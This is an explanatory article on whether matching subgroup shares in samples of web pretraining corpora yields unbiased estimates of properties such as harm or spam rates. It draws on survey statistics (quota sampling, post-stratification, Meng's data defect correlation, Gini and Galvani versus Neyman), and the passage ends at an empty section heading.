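# Does matching subgroup shares in a pretraining corpus make estimates of its properties hold? Survey weighting applied to web data

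## What does it mean to match subgroup shares in a survey or a training corpus?

A large language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, which today contains trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), mostly from the web. The builders of a corpus decide how much of it should be English or German, science or entertainment, prose or program code. They also report properties of the text, such as the fraction of documents that are harmful or of low quality. Nobody can read billions of documents, so they estimate these properties from a sample. An estimate can be wrong even when the sample has the same mix of languages and topics as the corpus. Pollsters ran the same risk in the twentieth century when they sent interviewers to find set numbers of men and women, and survey statistics has terms for what can go wrong.

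### One town and one crawl

Suppose a council wants to know what fraction of a town's 10,000 adults use the public library every month. Those adults are the target population, the full set that the claim is about. The council draws its sample from a list called the sampling frame, such as the electoral register. An adult who is missing from the frame cannot enter the sample, however large the sample is. The council also divides the adults into strata, which are non-overlapping subgroups. Here 6,000 adults are under fifty and 4,000 are fifty or over, so the subgroup shares are 60% and 40%.

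An interviewer who questions the first 100 people to leave the railway station has a convenience sample. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013), written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, defines convenience sampling as a method whose main consideration is how easily participants can be found or recruited. If the interviewer stays at the station until she has questioned exactly 60 adults under fifty and 40 older adults, she has a quota sample. Its age shares match the town's, but she has still met only rail passengers, and nobody knows what chance any given resident had of meeting her. For a stratified random sample, the council would draw 60 names at random from the under-fifties on the register and 40 at random from the rest. The age shares would be the same as in the quota sample, but every registered adult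 would have a known chance of selection.

Matching can also be done after the interviews. Suppose the interviewer set no quotas and interviewed 80 younger people, 16 of them library users, and 20 older people, 10 of them library users. The raw estimate is 26%. Post-stratification gives each younger person a weight of 60/80 = 0.75 and each older person a weight of 40/20 = 2, so that the weighted sample matches the town's age shares. The estimate becomes 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%. The weights correct the age balance, but they don't correct for any tendency of rail passengers to use the library less than other people their age.

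The same terms apply when the population is web pages instead of adults. Suppose the target population is the 10 million pages of one crawl, which a program collected by following links, and the question is what fraction of them are spam. The crawl's index is the frame, and the strata are English (60%) and all other languages (40%). A researcher who labels the first 100 pages in the first file has a convenience sample. If she picks 60 English pages and 40 others from sites she already knows, she has a quota sample. If she draws the 60 and the 40 at random from the index, she has a stratified random sample. If a sample has 80 English pages, 16 of them spam, and 20 other pages, 10 of them spam, post-stratification moves the estimate from 26% to 32%, as in the town. Sites that a researcher knows probably carry less spam than other sites in the same language. Choosing pages from those sites is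 an example of within-stratum selection, which means that documents in the same stratum have unequal chances of inclusion. This biases the estimate when those chances are related to the property being measured.

Quota samples sometimes give good estimates. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, published by Statistics Canada, describes quota sampling as widely used and successful under certain conditions. It is hard to know whether those conditions hold.

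### How a crawl becomes a training corpus

Corpus builders rarely use a raw crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for almost every step of its data processing, so it is a good example.

The builders started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 collections of Common Crawl, a public archive that covers only part of the web. Software then extracted the readable text from each page's code. Even this step involves a choice. For example, *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish model, did not use the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies because it contains boilerplate and remnants of menus.

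A block list then removed spam and adult sites. Simple rules removed documents that were too short, long, repetitive or full of symbols, and a language classifier kept only those with English text. This filtering left about 38.8 billion documents, a cut of 84.6%. Deduplication reduced the count to 12.8 billion after removing identical copies, 9.8 billion after removing near-copies, and 9.7 billion after a final pass over repeated passages.

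Other teams change the order and the thresholds. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed identical copies before applying any quality rules, reducing the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Their loosened rules later kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, where the conventional rules would have kept 12.7 billion. So two corpora from the same archive can contain quite different populations of pages, depending on a few cut-offs.

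After cleaning the web documents, the Olmo builders assigned each one to a domain, which in this literature means a source or a topic and corresponds to a stratum in a survey. They used one classifier to sort the documents into 24 topics and another to score their quality, then divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, for 480 subsets in all. Many pipelines have no such step. *CORTEX* (2026) lists four well-known web corpora (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) as lacking domain classification, so their topic shares are whatever remained after filtering.

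The builder sets the shares at the last step, through mixture weights. The Olmo 3 team trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted result, while limiting how often any domain could repeat. The chosen mixture raised the shares of science and software well above their natural levels.

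Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) describe the standard form of this step in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. Each domain *i* has a weight αᵢ, and the weights sum to one. The procedure picks domain *i* with probability αᵢ, then draws uniformly from its |Dᵢ| documents, so each document in the domain has probability αᵢ/|Dᵢ|. In survey terms, this is a stratified random draw with the cleaned pool as its frame.

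Olmo 3 does not sample uniformly within a topic. Its builders repeat the best documents and drop the worst. In one curve, they drop the bottom 40% by quality score and include the top 5% seven times. The topic matches its target share exactly, but the documents inside it have very unequal chances of inclusion. Unlike the chances in the station interviewer's sample, these are recorded, so an analyst can reweight the repeated documents, but weighting cannot recover the 40% that had no chance of inclusion.

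### Documents or tokens

Every share needs a unit, such as documents or tokens, and the choice of unit can change the shares greatly. The pool columns below are calculated from the document and token counts in *Olmo 3*.

| Source | Share of documents in the pool | Share of tokens in the pool | Share of tokens in the final mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 97.0% | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 1.0% | 10.4% | 13.6% |
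| Program code | 1.7% | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Papers in LaTeX | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

A PDF in the pool averages about 9,600 tokens and a web page about 840. A labeled sample in which 10% of the documents are PDFs therefore matches PDFs' share of the pool's tokens but overstates their share of its documents tenfold. Estimating prevalence, the fraction of documents with a given property, requires document shares, but mixture weights are usually token shares. Token shares also change with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, as Albalak and colleagues note.

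Published domain shares can be precise enough to describe a corpus but too coarse to weight a sample with. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, credits a developer for reporting every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, as a proportion of documents and to two significant figures. For domains it asks for one significant figure, so a reported 20% could mean anything from 15% to 25%.

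The percentages also depend on which text they cover. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the designed mixture for each stage of training, and the web share falls from 69.91% in the first stage to 10.49% in the last. The first stage was scheduled for about 8 trillion tokens but stopped after 6.4 trillion. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists about 16.35 trillion raw tokens for its first phase, or 23.05 trillion counting repeats, of which the run used roughly 20 trillion.

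### Choosing a mixture and estimating a rate

In the same German–English project, German makes up 7.2% of the first phase, whereas the recipe that the team adapted gave 5% to all languages other than English combined. The team wanted a model that was good at German, and because the 7.2% share doesn't estimate a true value, it should be judged by how well the model performs. By contrast, an estimate of the spam rate in a crawl should be judged by how close it is to the crawl's actual rate. For that estimate, the right subgroup shares are those of the crawl, which the builder can't choose.

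The two uses of matching are easy to confuse, partly because "distribution matching" has another meaning in machine learning. Albalak and colleagues use the term for methods that select data resembling a desired target, such as text that looks like Wikipedia, to get a better model. A builder can succeed at this and learn nothing about how common a property is on the web. Likewise, a harm rate from a random sample of Olmo 3's final mixture is a sound estimate for that mixture. It is little help in estimating the rate across the 9.7 billion web documents in the pool until someone reverses the topic weights and the repetition, and finds out what was in the discarded tiers.

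Li and colleagues provide a small example of content quality falling while the spread of topics barely changed. They tracked the entropy of their topic shares, a single number for how evenly documents spread over 26 topics. Between the end of rule-based filtering and the end of deduplication, entropy went from 4.419 to 4.417 bits, while their composite score for average content value fell by a fifth, from 0.380 to 0.302. Equal entropy does not prove equal shares, however, and they report that some topics lost more documents than others.

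"Matched" is also ambiguous because shares can be matched to different populations. *UniMax* (2023), a paper on sampling languages for multilingual models, divides a language's share of the training data by its native speakers' share of the world population. A ratio of one means that the two shares are equal. By this measure, the most under-represented languages in the training data of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, include Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi. A corpus could reproduce the language shares of the web exactly and still be far from matching the shares of native speakers.

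Whether an estimate holds depends on the target population, and there are at least four candidates. The nearest is the corpus the labelled sample came from. If the researcher sampled at random from all of it, generalising to that corpus only requires allowing for chance and labelling mistakes.

A claim about the crawl behind the corpus has to cover the pages that filtering and deduplication removed. For Olmo 3, only about 4% of the original web documents remain. Many of the removed documents were copies, so the claim must also specify whether a page fetched five times counts once or five times.

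A claim about the open web also applies to pages that no crawler visited. Baker and colleagues prefer the term "exclusion bias" to "coverage bias" when most of a target population had no chance of entering the sample, and the term fits here.

The fourth target is a later crawl, which does not exist when the researcher labels the sample. The researcher can update the subgroup shares when the new pages arrive, but has to assume that the rates inside each subgroup have stayed the same. That assumption can fail because spammers change their methods.

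### The balanced corpus in linguistics

Linguists built text collections with fixed shares of each kind of text long before anyone trained a language model on the web. *Representativeness, balance and sampling*, a teaching text, quotes two definitions of a representative corpus. Geoffrey Leech requires that findings from the corpus generalise to the variety of language it represents, while Douglas Biber requires that the sample include the full range of variability in the population. A corpus with a few texts of every kind, in the wrong proportions, could meet Biber's definition but not Leech's. A "balanced" corpus is meant to meet both by covering a wide range of text categories in proportion to their share of the language.

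The Brown Corpus of American English printed in 1961 became a model for later corpora. It has 500 texts of about 2,000 words each. *Basic structure of the corpus*, a guide from the Helsinki research unit VARIENG, lists 44 texts of news reportage, 27 of editorials, 17 of reviews and so on. According to ICAME's *Brown Corpus Manual*, the compilers used their judgment to set the number of samples in each category, then selected the samples at random. In most categories they drew from the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island. Brown is therefore largely a stratified random sample of two libraries, with category shares that a panel of experts chose.

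Selection was not always random. VARIENG's *Sampling techniques* explains that for the press sections of Brown and its British counterpart, LOB, the compilers sometimes took the next *suitable* article when the random pick was unavailable or too short. The guide concludes that these sections are not representative in the strict statistical sense. This problem can't be detected from the shares, because every category still has its full number of texts.

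The British National Corpus contains about 100 million words. Its designers set target percentages by subject, date and medium, and hoped to produce a "microcosm" of current British English. According to the teaching text, linguists generally accept the corpus as balanced, but any claim of balance is "largely an act of faith" because no reliable measure of balance exists.

Its warning about circular selection matters even more for web data. If compilers choose texts by the linguistic features they later mean to count, the counts reflect those choices. Quality filters create the same problem, because the rate of poor documents in a filtered corpus depends heavily on where the builder set the threshold. Web corpora also don't start from a design like Brown's. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) calls them "opportunistic samples" of publicly available text. Mixture weights set the proportions of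 such a sample without changing how documents entered it.

### What survey methodology offers

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that builders of training data should learn from survey methodology, the study of how to collect data from people. Their paper is mainly about labels and human feedback, the judgments that workers give on images, posts or a model's answers, and hardly covers crawled text. Much of it is about how the form of a question changes the answer. In one experiment they cite, labellers flagged more hate speech and more offensive language when the two questions were on separate screens. They also point out that labels are normally collected to teach a model patterns it can apply to new cases, not to produce a population estimate.

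The survey account of selection bias also applies to web data. Bias arises when the chance of taking part correlates with the answer. For example, a survey on health insurance that recruits in doctors' waiting rooms will overstate coverage, because insured people are more likely to be there. Link-following programs and filters similarly give web pages unequal chances of entering a corpus, and those chances may well correlate with spam or harm.

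Eckman and colleagues list weighting as a possible remedy but leave it to future tests to show whether it is useful for machine learning. They say weights help only if the data collectors have recorded the characteristics that affect both who participates and how they answer. Corpus builders mostly record language, topic and source. A page's popularity or the age of its site could affect both its chance of being included and its chance of being spam. Weighting on language and topic would correct for popularity and age only to the extent that they vary with language and topic.

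## When does matching the shares give the right answer?

A short calculation shows how much error can remain after the shares match. Number the strata h = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let Wₕ be the share of the target population's documents that fall in stratum h, and let μₕ be the true mean of some property y in that stratum. For harm, y is 1 for a harmful document and 0 for a harmless one, so μₕ is the stratum's harmful rate. The true overall rate is

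μ = Σ Wₕ μₕ

where Σ means adding up over all the strata.

This equation is arithmetic, so it holds for any property that a document either has or lacks, and for any way of dividing up the documents. Using it to compute the overall rate requires both the shares and the stratum rates, and a good deal of confusion comes from overlooking the rates. Matching supplies only the shares, so the rates have to come from the sampled documents. Some forum pages are harmful and others aren't, so the forum pages that someone managed to collect can have a different harmful rate from those that nobody collected.

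### The bias that remains

Give each document a chance π of entering the sample. Within a stratum, a document with twice the chance of another turns up twice as often on average. The sample mean therefore settles near a weighted mean, in which each document counts in proportion to its π:

expected sample mean in stratum h ≈ meanₕ(π × y) / meanₕ(π)

The mean of a product equals the product of the two means plus their covariance. Covariance is positive when documents with a high π tend to have a high y, negative when they tend to have a low y, and zero when the two are unrelated. Substituting this into the line above gives

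expected sample mean in stratum h ≈ μₕ + Covₕ(π, y) / meanₕ(π)

Now multiply each stratum by its correct share, add up, and subtract the true rate. What is left is the bias of an estimate with matched shares:

bias ≈ Σ Wₕ Covₕ(π, y) / meanₕ(π)

The result is approximate because the sample mean is a ratio of two random quantities, but the approximation is good unless a stratum contributes only a few documents. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives the same formula for a survey without strata, where π is a person's chance of filling in an online questionnaire. *A Comparison of Methods of Weighting Adjustment for Nonresponse* gives the version with strata, for surveys in which some people don't answer.

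A stratum adds nothing to the bias if every document in it has the same chance of inclusion, as in a random draw within the stratum. The same is true if the chances differ but are unrelated to y, or if y is the same for every document in the stratum. The formula doesn't depend on sample size, so collecting more documents in the same way doesn't change the bias.

Bethlehem gives a simpler expression for the bias when some documents have no chance of inclusion. The bias equals the excluded fraction times the difference between the means of the included and excluded parts. Suppose a filter drops 40% of the pages on some topic, and 10% of the dropped pages and 2% of the kept pages are harmful. The true rate for the topic is 5.2%. A random sample of the kept pages gives 2%, which is too low by 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points.

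### Three kinds of site

Suppose a crawl has 100,000 pages: 40,000 from news sites, 40,000 from forums and 20,000 from shops. Harmful pages make up 1% of the news pages, 6% of the forum pages and 0.5% of the shop pages. That makes 400 + 2,400 + 100 = 2,900 harmful pages, so the true rate is 2.9%.

Half of the forum pages come from moderated forums, where 2% of pages are harmful, and half from unmoderated ones, where 10% are. A researcher samples pages at random, except that a moderated page is three times as likely to enter the sample as an unmoderated one, perhaps because moderated forums attract more links. Her sample of 1,000 pages matches the three shares exactly, with 400 news pages, 400 forum pages and 200 shop pages.

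Her 400 forum pages will contain about 300 moderated pages, 6 of them harmful, and 100 unmoderated pages, 10 of them harmful. That makes 16 harmful pages in 400, or 4%, when the true rate for forums is 6%. Adding the 4 harmful news pages and 1 harmful shop page gives 21 in 1,000, so her overall estimate is 2.1%, more than a quarter below the true rate.

The bias formula gives the same result. If an unmoderated page has chance c and a moderated page has chance 3c, the mean chance in the forum stratum is 2c. The covariance between chance and harm is −0.04c. Dividing the covariance by the mean chance gives −0.02, so the forum estimate is two points too low. Forums make up 40% of the pages, so the overall estimate is 0.8 points too low.

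Other properties of the same forum pages come out differently.

| Property of a forum page | Moderated forums | Unmoderated forums | True forum rate | Rate in the forum sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mentions football | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Is harmful | 2% | 10% | 6% | 4% |

The stratum determines whether a page belongs to a forum, so matching the shares gives the correct share of forum pages in the crawl. The same is true of language shares when the strata are languages. These estimates can't be wrong, but they aren't informative, because the researcher supplied the shares herself. It is a little more useful to estimate a property that follows from the stratum but doesn't define it. For example, if the strata are languages, matching their shares will give nearly the right fraction of pages written from right to left.

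Football varies among forum pages, but moderation makes no difference to it, so the researcher's estimate for football is unbiased even though her preference for moderated forums made selection far from equal. Her estimate for harm is biased, because moderation affects both harm and the chance of collection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, makes the general point that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. If a builder shows that a sample reproduces some known property of a corpus, this is therefore little evidence that the sample also gives the right estimate of the corpus's harmful rate, unless the two properties are related to selection in a similar way.

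Matching can make an estimate worse. Suppose the researcher had set no quotas and had ended up with 25% news, 60% forums and 15% shops, with the same preference for moderated forums. Her raw estimate would be 0.25 × 1% + 0.60 × 4% + 0.15 × 0.5%, or about 2.7%, which is closer to the true 2.9% than the matched estimate is. Her sample had too many forum pages, which pushed the estimate up, and it favored moderated forums, which pushed the estimate down. Matching the shares removes only the upward error. This isn't a reason to leave shares unmatched, since nobody can count on errors to cancel.

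### How much a small correlation costs

The bias formula describes the average result over many repetitions of the same sampling process. Meng derives a companion to it that holds exactly for the one sample at hand. Let R be 1 for each document in the sample and 0 for every other document in the population. Then

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the population standard deviation of y, and ρ is the correlation between R and y. The proof uses the same algebra as before, with R in place of π, to show that the error equals the covariance of R and y divided by f. Because R takes only the values 0 and 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and writing the covariance as ρσ√(f(1 − f)) gives the identity. The identity holds however the sample arose, but it assumes that the recorded values are correct, so it does not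 account for labelling mistakes.

σ is large when documents differ a lot, which makes any estimate harder. The middle factor falls to zero as the sample grows to cover the whole population. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures how strongly being in the sample correlates with having the property. Under simple random sampling, the size of ρ is typically about 1/√N, where N is the number of documents in the population. For the 9.7 billion web documents in Olmo 3's cleaned pool, that is about 0.00001.

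To see what a larger ρ costs, Meng asks how big a simple random sample would have to be to have the same mean squared error. The answer is approximately

effective sample size ≈ (f/(1 − f)) / ρ²

Meng estimated a ρ of about 0.005 from a 2016 election survey. With that value and f = 0.01, the effective sample size is about 400. A 1% sample of the Olmo 3 pool would contain 97 million documents, but with the same ρ it would estimate a rate about as well as 400 documents drawn at random.

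A correlation of only 0.005 can cause a large relative error in the estimated rate of a rare property. Suppose 1% of pages are harmful, the sample contains 1% of all pages, and a harmful page is half as likely to be included as a harmless one. Then ρ is −0.005, and the harmful rate in the sample is about 0.5%, half the true rate.

For rare properties, reasoning directly from that ratio is easier. If the true rate is p, and a harmful page is r times as likely to be included as a harmless one, the measured rate is about rp / (rp + 1 − p). When p is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the measured rate is close to rp. If harmful pages are half as likely to be included, the measured rate is about half the true rate, whatever the sample size. In the forum example, a harmful forum page is about two-thirds as likely to be collected as a harmless one, so the measured rate in the forum sample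 is 4% instead of 6%.

Unlike ρ, the ratio doesn't depend on how much of the population the sample covers. If the sample shrinks from 1% of all pages to 0.01% and harmful pages remain half as likely to enter, ρ falls to about 0.0005, but the measured rate stays at 0.5% and the effective sample size stays at about 400. When the sample is a very small part of the corpus, a small ρ therefore doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

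The margin of error that the researcher reports does shrink as the sample grows. With 400 labelled pages and a measured rate of 0.5%, the usual 95% interval runs from about zero to 1.2% and includes the true rate of 1%. With a million pages, it runs from 0.49% to 0.51%, far below the true rate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Bethlehem calculates the largest possible bias by setting the correlation ρ to 1 or −1. For a probability survey with a 70% response rate, the bias can be at most 0.65 standard deviations. For a self-selected Dutch web survey that about 170,000 of 12.8 million adults answered, the limit is 8.61 standard deviations, 13 times as large. This comparison exaggerates the danger for yes-or-no properties. Their standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the web survey's limit would allow a proportion to be wrong by more than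 4, but the error can't exceed 1. Meng shows that ρ has a tighter limit for these properties. If half the population has the property and the sample is 1% of the population, ρ can't exceed about 0.1.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because every document in the sample has R = 1. A forum sample with a 4% harmful rate looks the same whether the forums' true rate is 4% or 6%, and matching the shares doesn't help to distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the sample, or an argument about how the documents got into it.

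### Two views of quotas

Survey statisticians disagree about whether such an argument is ever enough. In the design-based view, an estimate is trustworthy because of how the sample was drawn. Bethlehem takes this view, basing it on a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. If every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, π, a statistician can construct an unbiased estimate by weighting each sampled unit by 1/π, and can calculate the estimate's margin of error. In the forum example, each unmoderated page would count three times as much as a moderated one, and the forum estimate would return to 6%.

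This approach is attractive because it requires no theory about what makes pages harmful. Ardilly (2023), in *Can we rely on non-probability sampling?*, an article for the French statistical office INSEE, points out that random selection with equal chances balances a sample on average for every variable, including those nobody thought of. Quotas balance it only for the variables on the list, such as age in the station interviewer's case. Adding more quotas can help, but some other variable may still affect both the answers and the chance of selection.

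People often reply that real surveys rarely meet the design-based conditions either. The theory requires full coverage and response, and Brick (2014) asks whether a survey with poor coverage and many refusals is still a probability sample. The conditions are much easier to meet for a claim about a corpus that a builder has in full on disk than in a household survey. The builder can list every document, draw a random sample and read everything in it, so there is no nonresponse.

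The model-based view starts from the property being estimated rather than from how the documents were drawn. Smith (1983), in *On the Validity of Inferences from Non‐Random Samples*, examined when an analyst may ignore how a non-random sample was selected, particularly in post-stratification and quota sampling. Sugden and Smith (1984) trace that line of work to Donald Rubin's 1976 paper on missing data, which treated sampling as a special case where y is missing for the units outside the sample. Selection is ignorable given the strata if, within each stratum, a document's chance of inclusion doesn't depend on y. The covariances in the bias formula are then zero, and a quota sample with the right shares gives an unbiased estimate.

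*A theory of quota surveys* (Deville, 1991) gives two mathematical justifications for quotas. *Jean-Claude Deville's contributions to survey theory and official statistics* (Ardilly, Haziza and colleagues, 2023) explains both and their weaknesses. One justification models the sampling by treating a quota sample as a stratified random sample, with a simple random draw inside each stratum. This requires interviewers to be completely neutral in choosing people, which Ardilly and colleagues call "a pretty daring assumption".

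The other way is to model the property, and assume that each unit's value is its stratum's mean plus a random deviation that averages zero. The post-stratified estimate is then the best unbiased one. How the interviewer chose people within a stratum no longer matters, as long as the same model applies to people inside and outside the sample. Ardilly and colleagues call this condition essential to the calculation but questionable, at least when nobody closely supervises the interviewers. It fails in the forum example, because the collected forum pages have an average harmful rate of 4%, while the forum stratum as a whole has 6%.

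The two camps agree on the algebra. Design-based statisticians make the covariance zero by sampling at random, while model-based statisticians argue that it is already close to zero for the property being estimated. That argument can be reasonable when, for example, a researcher takes the first pages in a file whose order is unrelated to harm, which is as good as sampling at random. It is much harder to argue that a crawler that follows links, or a filter built to remove bad pages, selects pages in a way unrelated to harm. Deville himself concluded that random sampling remained indispensable for large official surveys.

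One statistical advantage of quotas is that estimates vary less from sample to sample, because quotas prevent a sample from having far too many or too few members of a subgroup. Ardilly shows that a small quota sample can therefore have a lower total error than a simple random sample of the same size, until the sample is large enough for bias to dominate. In the forum example this happens at about 120 pages. Part of the lower variation there isn't a real advantage, because it comes from the quota sample picking up fewer harmful pages. A sample of 120 pages would also contain only three or four harmful ones, too few to estimate a rate of 2.9% precisely.

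Surveyors usually turn to quotas because they have no list of the population or can't afford to follow up with the people on it. Neither reason applies to a corpus on disk, so quota sampling one is hard to defend. A random draw is impossible from pages that a filter has already deleted or from next year's crawl, so claims about those pages require some kind of model.

### What finer strata can and cannot do

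Supporters of quota sampling often say that using enough quotas makes up for not sampling at random. *Analyzing Quota Sample Data* (Gschwend, 2005) reports their claim that a quota sample can approximate a stratified random sample if it simultaneously controls for sex, age, occupation, social class, education, region and size of town.

This sometimes works. If the researcher in the forum example splits forums into moderated and unmoderated, she has four strata with shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and every page within a stratum has the same chance of collection. Her estimate becomes 0.4 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 2.9%, which is exactly right. The split works because moderation accounts for all of the relation between harm and the chance of collection.

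It also requires her to know what fraction of the crawl's forum pages are moderated. She can't estimate this from her own sample, since three-quarters of its forum pages are moderated and the true fraction is a half. Many of the variables that would remove bias have this drawback, because the researcher can record them for her own pages but doesn't know how common they are in the target population.

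Matching shares across finer strata does not reduce the bias if the strata are split on the wrong variable. Suppose she divides forums by language, and moderation is equally common in every language. Each language's forum sample then shows 4%, and the overall estimate stays at 2.1%.

A researcher can also look for strata in which pages have similar chances of inclusion, rather than strata in which the pages themselves are alike. Survey statisticians do this with propensity scores. They fit a model that predicts whether someone takes part, then group people with similar predicted chances. Bethlehem cites a finding by William Cochran that five such groups usually remove a large part of the bias. The predictors must explain who takes part, and the researcher must have them for both participants and nonparticipants. Olmo 3's builders are unusually well placed to do this for their own mixture,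 because they decided how often to repeat a document based on its topic and quality tier. Pages in the same topic and tier should have roughly equal chances, except in the tiers that the builders dropped.

Finer strata also increase variance. Olmo 3 has 480 combinations of topic and tier, so a labelled sample of 1,000 documents has an average of about two in each. Some combinations would have none, and most would show a harmful rate of zero by chance. Even the single split in the forum example increases variance. Unmoderated forums hold 20% of the crawl's pages and most of its harmful ones, but they supply only 100 of the 1,000 sampled pages, so each of those pages has to count double. This raises the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, from 0.45 to 0.66 points. The split is still well worth making at this sample size, because it removes a bias of 0.8 points.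 With only 100 pages in total, the typical error would be about 1.6 points without the split and 2.1 points with it. The split reduces the typical error only when the sample has more than about 360 pages.

The same trade-off appears in the weighted version of Meng's identity. When the sample is a small fraction of the population, unequal weights multiply the error by about √(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. A CV of 1 makes the error 41% larger unless the weights also reduce the correlation between selection and the property. Weights of 1/π are especially risky when π, the estimated chance of selection, is very small, because a slight mistake in π then produces a large mistake in the weight, and a few documents can dominate the estimate.

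*Weighting Adjustments*, a set of online notes on missing data, tabulates when adjustment helps. Weighting by strata strongly related to both the property and the chance of inclusion lowers bias. If the strata are related to only one of these, weighting doesn't change bias, but it lowers variance when the strata are related to the property and raises variance when they are related to inclusion. The table also lists lower variance when both relations are strong, but that can only be a rule of thumb, because splitting on moderation, which is strongly related to both harm and inclusion, raised the standard error.

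Matching a sample on several variables can still give a wrong estimate if the quotas don't fix how those variables combine. Crossed quotas fix the number of documents for every combination, such as English forums and German news sites. Marginal quotas fix only the total for each language and the total for each type of site, which is easier because it requires far fewer population figures. Suppose that half of a crawl is in English, half comes from forums and half from news sites, and each of the four combinations holds a quarter of the pages. The harmful rate is 9% for forums in other languages and 1% for everything else, so the true rate is 3%. A sample of 40 English forum pages, 10 English news pages, 10 other forum pages and 40 other news pages meets every marginal quota, but it will give 1.8% on average, even if we select pages at random within each combination.

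Marginal quotas would have been enough if the effects of language and site type added up. Suppose the rates were 1% for English news, 3% for English forums, 4% for other news and 6% for other forums, so that being on a forum adds two points in either case. The true rate would be 3.5%, and the same lopsided sample would also give 3.5%. Because the effects may not add up, Ardilly and colleagues recommend crossed quotas where the figures exist. But when a corpus builder publishes language shares in one list and topic shares in another, an outsider can match only the margins.

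## How have quota samples and weighted opt-in surveys done against known results?

An election, a census or a public register sometimes gives the true figure that a survey was meant to estimate. Comparing the two shows how much error can remain after the survey has matched its subgroup shares.

### Twenty-nine Italian districts

In November 1926 the Italian statistics institute had to clear the rooms that held the household forms from the 1921 census. It would normally have destroyed the forms, but its president decided to keep about 15% as a sample of the whole country, which researchers could use for questions nobody had thought of yet. In *Di una applicazione del metodo rappresentativo all'ultimo censimento italiano della popolazione*, Gini and Galvani (1929) describe how they chose the sample.

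The forms were stored by administrative area, so they decided to keep whole districts. They first considered drawing 29 of the 214 districts at random, but calculated that the mean income in such a draw had only about an 8% chance of falling within 1.5% of the national mean. So they chose by hand, ranking the districts by birth rate, taking every tenth, and adding a few to cover the larger cities and the missing regions. This first group matched the national birth rate very well but matched poorly on variables they had not yet considered. They then swapped districts in and out until they had 29 that came close to the national average on seven variables: the birth, death and marriage rates, the share of men in farming, the share of people living in towns and villages, mean taxable income, and altitude.

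Four of the seven averages came within 1.5% of the national figure, and all seven came within 10%. Gini and Galvani then checked two variables they had not matched. Natural increase was off by only 2%, but it is births minus deaths, and they had matched both. Population density was 11.5% too low, and the sample contained none of the most crowded districts, such as Naples and Milan.

The sample did worse on the relationships between variables. Of the 36 pairwise correlations among the nine variables, 32 were off by more than 10% and 16 by more than 100%. The correlation between marriage rate and income was off by 3,900%, although the sample had nearly the right average for both. A relative error this large is possible only if the true correlation is close to zero, so the percentage makes the error look larger than it is. Gini and Galvani concluded that no sample is representative in general.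 A sample can be called representative only of particular features of particular variables, and in practice only of those that someone has checked.

### Neyman's case for random selection

The statistician Jerzy Neyman used the Italian sample as his main example of what was wrong with choosing samples by judgment. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), he wrote that agreement on the averages of other variables was "often poor". His theoretical objections are more convincing than this claim, which was slightly overstated because Gini and Galvani had tested only two such averages and one of them passed.

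One objection was that the units were too large. Sampling 29 districts, some with a million people, is like making a single bet of £100, whereas sampling thousands of small units is like making a hundred bets of £1. Gini and Galvani had conceded that drawing communes at random from the country's 8,354 would have worked better than drawing districts at random, and that stratifying the communes would have been better still, but they thought it too hard to stratify on several variables at once. Neyman replied that the 214 districts could have served as the strata, with a few communes drawn at random from each.

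He also objected that matching an average is safe only if the property of interest has a straight-line relationship with the matched variable. He plotted income against birth rate for all the Italian districts, and the relationship was far from straight. Suppose, similarly, that spam is common among very short and very long web pages and rare in between. A sample of medium-length pages can match the crawl's average page length and contain almost no spam. Matching the shares of short, medium and long pages would avoid this error, so the objection applies less to subgroup shares than to averages. Matching those shares does not correct for selection within each length band.

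Neyman proposed to call a sampling method representative only if it lets the researcher work out how accurate the estimate is, whatever the unknown properties of the population. Stratified random sampling meets that standard. He had advised a survey of Polish workers that divided 123,383 small census areas into 113 strata and drew 1,621 areas at random. The census results that could have confirmed its estimates were not yet out when he wrote, so he had no direct proof that his method had done better than the one used by the Italians Gini and Galvani. He argued instead that only his method allowed the likely error to be calculated.

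According to Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, Neyman's paper led to a strong shift towards random selection, and most national statistical offices adopted it for their major surveys, while other methods stayed in wide use elsewhere. Gini and Galvani's idea also survived in a changed form. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a Statistics Canada review, describes a later technique, used for business surveys in Europe and especially in France, that draws units at random while also matching known totals.

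### Two presidential elections

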